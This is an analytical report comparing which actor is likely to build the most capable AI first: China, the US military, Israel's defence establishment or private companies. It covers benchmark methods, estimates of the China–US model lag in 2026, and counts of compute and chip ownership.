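# Who is likely to build the most capable AI first: China, the US military, Israel's defence establishment and private companies compared

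## The question and the four kinds of actor

People who ask who will build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) first usually have one of four candidates in mind: China, the US military, Israel's defence establishment, or the private companies, most of them American, that sell chatbots to the public. The companies publish a good deal about what they build, but the militaries publish little, so people can believe that a military already has something better. Ranking the candidates requires defining "the most capable AI" and what would count as getting there first.

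### What a frontier model is

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Software for a single job, such as matching faces or guiding a missile, is not general-purpose, so an army can be very good at it and still have no frontier model.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called *weights*, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers arrive at these numbers. In pre-training, they feed in text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. The process repeats over billions or trillions of examples, taking weeks or months and using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model,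 partly by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from letting them work longer on each question, which also uses chips.

Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model, given enough hardware, without repeating any of this.

*Compute* is the processing power that trains and runs models. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed on chips. Some lawmakers use that count to define a frontier model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the state's definition as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training. Three US states and the European Union now have statutes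 on the most capable models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. But a legal threshold stays fixed as the technology advances. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so a model can be "frontier" under Californian law and still be well behind the best. Only the relative meaning of "frontier", based on how a model compares with others, is useful for judging who is first.

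Chips need electricity, and training needs data and skilled people. The United States has by far the most AI researchers of any country, as Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports, although the number of AI scholars moving there has dropped 89% since 2017. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) concedes that China also has talent, along with plenty of data and abundant, cheap energy. Anthropic is a leading American developer, and the policy paper argues for keeping advanced chips out of China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

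A cheaper route is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it can keep a follower close to the leader but cannot by itself put the follower ahead.

### Four actors that are not alike

Many separate organisations develop AI in China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists more than a dozen Chinese firms with their own model families, including the internet giants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips.

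Gul counts this spread as a strength because China can stay near the frontier even if one or two firms stumble. The argument is weaker for getting there first, since a single developer will build the winning model and dozens are drawing on a limited supply of chips. The Chinese state also has its own priorities. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, it is promoting AI in manufacturing, health care and education through its "AI Plus" initiative, and has limited imports of Nvidia chips to protect domestic chipmakers. Anthropic says the Chinese army buys its models from the same commercial developers.

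The US military is mostly a customer too. It pays the companies that train the models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts worth up to $200 million each. Given the cost of a leading system, these contracts were plainly not meant to pay for a rival one. Total American public investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 was about $20.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The same index, as reported by Quartz, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, fourteen times as much. The public figure may omit classified spending, so the comparison cannot rule out a hidden effort, but it does indicate the scale on which such an effort would have to compete.

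Israel's defence establishment consists of military units such as the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, the Ministry of Defence with its research directorate, and state-owned arms makers such as Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries. None of them sells a general-purpose model. The Israeli plans for a national model that surfaced in November 2026 came from the civilian side of government. According to Walla's *מדינה שלא שולטת ב-AI שלה לא שולטת בעצמה* (2026), the head of the national AI directorate presented one such plan, arguing that electricity, water and hospitals should not depend on foreign companies. NEWSru.co.il's *В Израиле создан Национальный институт искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that a new National AI Institute will work within that directorate, which is part of the Prime Minister's Office. That same month, The Jerusalem Post's opinion article *Israel built the Iron Dome*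 was still urging the government to fund frontier model development in the 2027 state budget.

The fourth kind of actor is private companies. Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making models. This category overlaps with the others, since Alibaba is a private company in China and OpenAI works for the Pentagon. The comparison only makes sense if each developer appears once, so Alibaba and DeepSeek belong under China, and "the private companies" means the rest, including American companies whose largest customer is the military.

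### Builder, holder and user

Much of the disagreement about who is ahead comes from confusing three roles an actor can have. The *builder* trains the model, the *holder* controls a copy of its weights, and the *user* only has access to it, usually through someone else's servers.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons and belongs to the Energy Department rather than the military. It is an in-between case because it did not train o3, but running the model on a government machine makes it close to being a holder, whatever its agreement with OpenAI allows it to do with the weights. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processors, whereas pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A government can therefore run a frontier model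 on a machine far too small to have trained it, so the presence of such a model on a classified supercomputer is not evidence of a classified training programme.

The US military is probably ahead of China's in the AI its soldiers can use, but no public evidence supports the claim that it has built a better model than any Chinese developer has. American forces work with recent versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Chinese army buys Chinese models, and Anthropic estimates that the top American systems are at least several months ahead of those.

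Even as a user of AI, the US military can be ahead of a foreign army but behind a civilian with a personal subscription. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal subscription to Anthropic's Claude accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on the military's platform or connect it to an inbox. The military's position also depends on its suppliers. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 moving its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute with the company over contract terms.

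### Three finish lines

"First" can mean at least three things, and the choice between them changes who looks strong.

The simplest finish line is *the best model at a given date*. Anyone can check who has it, at least among models on the market, but the answer depends heavily on the date chosen. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model, according to Stanford HAI, so a contest that ended that month would have been a draw. This finish line favours companies that release new models often over a programme that expects to be strong in five years.

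The question could also mean who will be first to reach a fixed level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. CNAS also warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event. A column in Asia Times argues that researchers disagree so much about what AGI is that nobody could say when someone had reached it.

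A narrower level avoids some of this trouble. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help, an ability that can be tested. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had reached this level first, China's government would have had first use of the ability against American infrastructure. When the level is fixed, an actor can win by a single week, even in secret. Unreleased models therefore matter a lot, and secretive actors look stronger than they do on any public ranking.

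The most demanding version is *the first to a lasting lead*. Anthropic means this kind of lead when it says in its paper that the United States and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months by 2028, provided they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese firms from distilling American models. Anthropic competes with those firms, so it has a stake in the policy. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether such a lead would hold. It reports that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls, and adds that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Those figures conflict with Anthropic's "at least several months", and the gap is itself hard to measure. Either way, this version favours whoever controls the supply of chips and can keep its model weights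 from being stolen. It also makes any single company look weaker than the American industry as a whole, because the American firms keep overtaking one another. China can prevent anyone else from winning in this sense by staying close behind.

The same facts can give different answers depending on what "first" means. Suppose company A has the best model on 31 December, the chosen date. Company B then reaches the agreed level of general ability in March, followed by company A in April and a Chinese developer in September. Company A is first if the test is who has the best model on the chosen date, but company B is first if the test is who reaches the agreed level soonest. If the test is a lasting lead, defined as twelve months over every rival, nobody has one.

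### The objection that there is no race to a finish

Many specialists think it is a mistake to focus on who will build the most capable AI first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American security circles are preparing for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon", in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding supports this view with historical evidence in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to the summary in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he finds that technological leadership has depended less on breakthrough inventions than on putting them to use across a country. The Asia Times column gives the example of electricity, which nobody owned and which benefited those who wired their factories. Liu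 and Widder's *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026) questions how real the race is, and compares American alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025 with the alarm over the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

There is evidence for this objection. Brookings reports that Chinese companies put much of their effort into cheap, efficient models and into robots, cars and phones, and most of their leading models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone may download the weights. Chinese models have now been downloaded more times in total than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on a model from Alibaba. A country could benefit greatly from AI without ever having the best model. CNAS similarly argues that AGI would not bring geopolitical dominance until somebody applied it to something valuable at a tolerable cost. Even Anthropic, which wants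 an American lead more than most, says that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line. It lists adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability as other areas of competition, though it ranks the capability of the models above them.

These arguments concern how much a lead matters. Which developer trains the strongest model first is a separate question of fact, and it has an answer even if the lead matters less than newspapers suppose. A lead probably does matter for some purposes. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker with the same early access could have looked for those bugs first. But the critics do show that "first" means nothing until someone defines it. An assessor should name a date, a testable level of capability or a length of lead before comparing developers. A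 date is the best place to start because it needs the fewest assumptions, and because the other two definitions depend on knowing who is ahead and by how much.

The assessment then moves from what is easy to see to what is hard. It begins with released models, which anyone can test, and then covers the chips, power and money that limit what each actor could train next. It uses both measurements to examine each actor in turn, starting with the leading companies, including their unreleased models, followed by China, the US military and Israel's defence establishment. It then considers whether a secret programme could have escaped notice and whether theft or a government takeover could give the best model to someone who did not build it, before estimating probabilities.

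## How to measure the gap between released models

Evaluators usually compare released models using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Their estimates of how far one Chinese model trailed American models in the summer of 2026 still ranged from six weeks to eleven months, mostly because they chose different tests and defined the gap differently.

### Why one benchmark misleads

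The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 collected its first results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 beat every American model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model seven months old. Using only one of these benchmarks would put China either ahead or more than half a year behind, depending on which was chosen.

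A benchmark can also be too easy to tell models apart. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro on three high-school mathematics competitions, both scored between 96% and 100%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek 46%. The mathematics scores do not show that the two models are equally good at mathematics, because neither could have scored much higher. A test that is far too hard also fails to tell models apart, because they all score close to zero.

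Averaging several benchmarks helps, but someone still has to choose and weight them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a widely quoted average called the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version combines nine evaluations covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In July 2026, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability, which seems fair. It ranks models in roughly the order that users do, but it places a developer that is strong in coding higher than its mathematics results would justify.

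### Putting models and tests on one scale

Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, solves it by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Applied to AI, each model gets one number for capability (θ), and each test gets one for difficulty (d) and another for slope (a). The formula for the expected score is:

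P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

P is the model's chance of success, which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope sets how quickly P rises as capability passes difficulty, so a test with a steep slope clearly separates models of similar strength.

Suppose model A has a capability of 150 and model B has 156, and that all three tests below have a slope of 0.2.

| Test | Difficulty | Model A (150) | Model B (156) |
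|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 130 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Medium | 153 | 35.4% | 64.6% |
| Hard | 175 | 0.7% | 2.2% |

The difference in capability is six points on all three tests. On the easy test it is barely visible, on the medium test B seems nearly twice as good, and on the hard test B succeeds three times as often but still fails almost everything. If the slope were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the scores on the medium test would be 18% and 82%.

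Nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties beforehand. The evaluator starts from a table of scores, with gaps where a model was not run on a test, and a computer adjusts all the unknown numbers until the formula reproduces the scores as closely as possible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, uses this method for its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150.

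CAISI uses a simpler version of the formula, without the slope. It fits the formula to individual tasks, gives five subject areas equal weight, and scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds.

The ECI reduces everything a model can do to one number, which works poorly for models with uneven abilities, such as K3, which is brilliant at web pages but mediocre at hard mathematics. Scores also change when new results come in. Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of about 160 in July 2026 and 162.5 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September, although the model was the same. The gap between two models should therefore not be calculated from scores taken in different months.

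### Turning points into months

"How far behind is China?" can mean two things. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, which can be measured from past results alone. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability, which has to be forecast. The two lags would be equal if both sides improved at the same steady speed, but they differ when the leader has just improved suddenly or when either side changes pace.

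Converting a gap in points into months requires assuming a rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year. An eight-point gap therefore equals about seven months at the recent rate and sixteen months at the older one.

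Epoch AI also has the longest record, which compares American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 onwards. It found that every model at the frontier had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

That range partly reflects the calendar, since the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. In Epoch's September data, the best Chinese model on 15 July 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with an ECI of 153.6. American developers had passed that level between mid-November and mid-December 2025, so China was seven to eight months behind. The next day Moonshot announced K3 and the lag fell to about five months, although the progress behind K3 had taken much longer than a day.

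The gap between open-weight and closed models is not the same as the gap between the United States and China, although people often use it as a stand-in. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 ECI points on average, according to Epoch AI. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months, so neither figure can be safely calculated from the other.) The two gaps look alike because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But Alibaba did not release the weights of its Qwen3-Max, and American companies publish weights too. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came out two days before GPT-5 and scored 140.7 against GPT-5's 150. A company's open model can be much weaker than its best one, so an assessor who looks only at downloadable Chinese models may underrate China.

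### Kimi K3 worked through

K3 is a good test case because scaling01 published the whole calculation.

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 49 days earlier, and below Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. American developers had therefore passed K3's level between those two releases, 1.2 to 1.6 months before K3. Placing K3 proportionally between the two models gives a gap of 1.48 months. scaling01 also drew a curve through each country's successive best models and found the curves were 2.9 months apart. This method gives less weight to one unusually good release.

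The ECI calculation works the same way. Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 computed a preliminary score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) from the first benchmark results. This put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The proportional estimate was 5.3 months because K3 scored barely above the older model. Trend lines through the two countries' best models were 6.1 months apart.

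In Epoch AI's September data, K3's score had risen to 157.3, but the American scores had also risen and K3 was still between the same two models. The estimated gap is therefore still between 4.4 and 5.3 months, with a proportional estimate of 4.9. The 90% interval for K3's new score is 154.7 to 159.7. Comparing the ends of that interval with the American release dates gives a gap of just under four months to just over seven, before allowing for uncertainty in the American scores.

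For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 took Claude Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and its ECI of 161 is an estimate based on Anthropic's own version of the index. The trend of China's best models would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Moonshot's models were improving faster and would reach it on 23 December 2026, after 8.6 months. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months around the Chinese trend. These lags are also counted from April. More than three months had passed by the time K3 came out, so the remaining wait was about five to eight months.

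| Measure of K3's lag | Compared with | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend curves | All the best American models | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest models | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | All the best American models | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, Moonshot's trend | Mythos Preview | 8.6 |
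| Forward-looking, Chinese trend | Mythos Preview | 11 |

These figures differ because they measure the gap in different ways, not because any of them is mistaken. The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to coding and agent work, which K3 does best, while the results behind K3's ECI included FrontierMath, where it was weak. This explains most of the difference between the estimates of one and a half months and five months. The trend estimates are longer because K3 was better than earlier Chinese releases suggested it would be, and a line fitted to all the releases only partly reflects that jump. Mythos Preview does not affect the backward-looking lag, because K3 was far behind it, but the forward-looking lag is the time needed to match it.

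Of the six figures, the ECI estimate of about five months best shows how far behind China was in July 2026. It covers more kinds of ability than the Artificial Analysis index and does not require a forecast. The blogger thezvi reached a similar answer by judgement in *On Kimi K3*, putting K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He also thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The forward-looking figure has a wide range, but it is the one needed to estimate when China will have an attacker's tool as good as Mythos Preview.

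### What government evaluators found

Epoch relies largely on public benchmarks, while government evaluators can write their own and keep them secret. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. CAISI ran nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and placed the model on a chart fitted to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

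Two of the nine benchmarks are not public. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. Outsiders cannot inspect its tasks or repeat the result, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, especially because the undisclosed tests show some of the widest gaps. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, they scored 81% and 74%.

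CAISI has some answers to this. A secret test cannot leak into training data, and the agency committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. A better answer is that in CAISI's results, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini got 73% on the public software test and 41% on PortBench, almost exactly DeepSeek's pattern. If PortBench were tilted against Chinese models, an American model with a similar score on the public test should have done better on it. More likely, PortBench is harder and separates strong models that score about the same on the public test.

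The ECI, which does not use PortBench, also supports CAISI's estimate. In Epoch AI's September data, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, between OpenAI's o3-pro (June 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). That puts it eight and a half to ten and a half months behind, a slightly larger gap than CAISI reported.

The eight-month gap is less convincing as a measure of China's lag, because that depends on the country's best model, which does not always come from its best-known developer. Four days before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which has an ECI of 151.0 and was five to six and a half months behind. The two models' uncertainty intervals overlap, so it is not certain which is more capable. CAISI described V4 Pro only as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

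CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber security it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar result in cyber security. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the institute ran 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps.

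The two institutes then tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. One test, ExploitBench, scores how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarises a newspaper report on the evaluation. In the most serious outcome, the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

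In the other test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times.

K3 scored 44 percentage points below the newest American models on ExploitBench, but this doesn't put it years behind, because it scored only a little below models that were two or three months old. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had run the test on two models already on sale, and GPT-5.5 got 41% and Opus 4.8 got 38%. The newest American models, at 76%, had pulled far ahead of their own predecessors on this skill. The result is also weak evidence of K3's overall ability. UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone,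 so they gave it a wider margin of error than other models. They ran the American models with outside safety filters switched off, which is the right way to compare the builders but overstates what an ordinary customer can do with the models.

### Why percentages do not convert into months

Newspapers tend to report the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from a *preference leaderboard*, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them and vote for the better one.

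Leaderboards of this kind usually turn the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Only the difference in points between two ratings is meaningful, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points and the follower 1,460, voters will prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The leader's rating is 2.7% higher, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut that to 1.6% without changing voters' preferences. People also vote for answers they like, which may have little to do with whether a model can finish a week's programming.

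ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The analysts attributed much of the narrowing to GLM-5.2, which had just topped a world ranking for coding by agents. CAISI placed the same model six months behind, but the two findings are compatible because a model can lead in one kind of coding and trail in most other things.

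China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent" by October, the lowest on record. Later that month Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of its index, on which the best Chinese model scored 46 and the best American model 58, a gap of 21%. In October, China could therefore appear either nearly level with the US or a fifth behind, depending only on the scale used.

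Even the ECI is misleading when expressed as a percentage. K3 scores only 3.2% below Fable 5, but that is a difference of 5.1 points, and the American frontier has needed more than four months to gain that much. Percentages are useful for tracking one index over time, provided its tests stay the same. To compare a percentage gap with a lag in months, an assessor has to use the scores to find when the leader passed the follower's level.

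### Other errors that shrink or stretch the gap

Developers naturally choose to publish results that favour their models. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But as scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none covered cyber security, biology or very long documents. Developers' own results often show a smaller gap than outside tests do. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI found a lag of eight. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, models no more than two months old, but in CAISI's private software test it was well behind the older Opus 4.6. American companies choose their benchmarks too, so comparisons should rely on outside evaluators for every developer.

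*Training to the test* is harder to detect. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, or the questions can get into the training data by accident. Either way, the model's score rises faster than its ability. The best check is to compare results on public and private tests, though a private test may simply be harder, as the case of GPT-5.4 mini shows. scaling01 found that since the autumn of 2025 Chinese developers have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Training to the test could explain this, but so could distillation or the advantage of following a path that someone else has already found, and the scores are not enough to separate these causes.

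Effort also affects scores, because a model that works longer on each question usually does better. thezvi notes that Moonshot's published scores for K3 came from its maximum effort setting, at which it typically produced much more text per answer than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. Cost per task is a rough way to compare effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, so on that index at least, K3's third place did not come from spending more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

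Release dates are another source of error, because developers may wait different lengths of time between finishing a model and releasing it. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If a Chinese developer releases a model within days of finishing it, comparing release dates makes the gap look about six weeks shorter than it is. scaling01 suggests that allowing for more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the measured lag. That figure is a guess, because Chinese developers rarely say when they finished a model, but release dates probably do understate how far behind they are.

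### The gap in December 2026

Chinese models fell further behind American ones as the year ended, even though several Chinese developers released new models. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the Artificial Analysis scores as of 8 December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places, and Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had come out five days earlier and was twelfth with 47, level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 had 42. The Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01.

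The article contrasts the 18-point gap with a 4-point gap in January. That comparison exaggerates the change, because Artificial Analysis replaced the index on 27 October. The new version gives 60% of its weight to tests whose questions or answers are not public, up from 45%, and 55% to four complicated agent tasks. Chinese models are weak at these. When the new index launched, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a test of independent research and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

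Scores since October are comparable because the tests stayed the same. In about six weeks, the best American score rose from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18.

Epoch AI's September data cover releases only up to mid-August, so the gap in early December 2026 has to be inferred. If Chinese developers had kept pace with the Americans after K3, they would still have been about five months behind. If they had made no progress since K3, they would have been about nine and a half months behind, because American models passed K3's level in mid-February. They did make some progress, but since late October they have advanced much more slowly than the Americans. A reasonable estimate for early December is six to nine months, which is longer than in July and close to the average since 2023. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall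 behind* (Ahmed, 2026), written in late November, also gives nine months as the upper limit.

The estimate could be out of date within weeks, because one strong Chinese release would shorten the lag, as K3 did in July, and another American release would lengthen it.

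## How to count each actor's chips, power and money

The models on sale show what developers had finished weeks or months earlier. A developer's compute strongly affects what it can train next, and outsiders can estimate that compute even when the developer publishes nothing about its models.

Compute is the best indicator available to outsiders because chips are hard to hide. A handful of companies design nearly all the world's AI chips, and most are publicly traded and must report their revenue. The chips fill buildings that satellites can photograph, and the largest need as much electricity as a city. A new training method leaves no such trace. Compute also greatly affects how capable an AI is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calls the growth of compute in training and research "a crucial ingredient in the improvement of AI capabilities".

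An actor without enough chips cannot train a frontier model from scratch, however good its researchers are. Having plenty of chips is much weaker evidence that an actor will succeed, since a company with a million chips can still produce a mediocre model.

### The size of a training run

Four numbers determine how much arithmetic goes into a training run:

FLOP = chips × operations per second × share in use × seconds

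The operations per second figure is the top speed of one chip. The share in use is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 40% is a reasonable share in use:

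100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is three times California's legal threshold for a frontier model. If the share in use were 30%, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50%, 3.9 × 10²⁶. The speed of 10¹⁵ is for calculations with 16-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so a developer that trained entirely in 8 bits could reach about 6 × 10²⁶ with the same chips. An outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that is still accurate enough to tell a frontier developer from one with a tenth of the hardware.

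Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, would need almost ten years to finish the same run if each of its 2,560 processors is roughly comparable to an H100.

A chip count can be converted into power using the H100's maximum of 700 watts. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, because the servers, network and cooling also need electricity. At 1,300 to 1,400 watts per chip, 100,000 H100s need at least 130 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure for xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, which had 200,000 chips and required 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip. Its hardware cost $7 billion. At the same price per chip, the chips and servers for the 90-day run would cost about $3.5 billion.

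The conversion from power to chips goes out of date quickly because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its power capacity year by year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts its figures into H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, or 103,000 H100 equivalents, and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.7 million. Power per H100 equivalent fell from about 1,900 watts to 1,100 over that period. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 capacity would give fewer than a million H100 equivalents.

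### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI counts chips of every make in *H100-equivalents*. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and software, which can matter a lot when running a model for customers. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

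By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned a quarter of them, mostly chips of its own design. The table lists the main owners at that date, with shares calculated from the 20 million total.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
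| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | About 1 million | Just over 5% |
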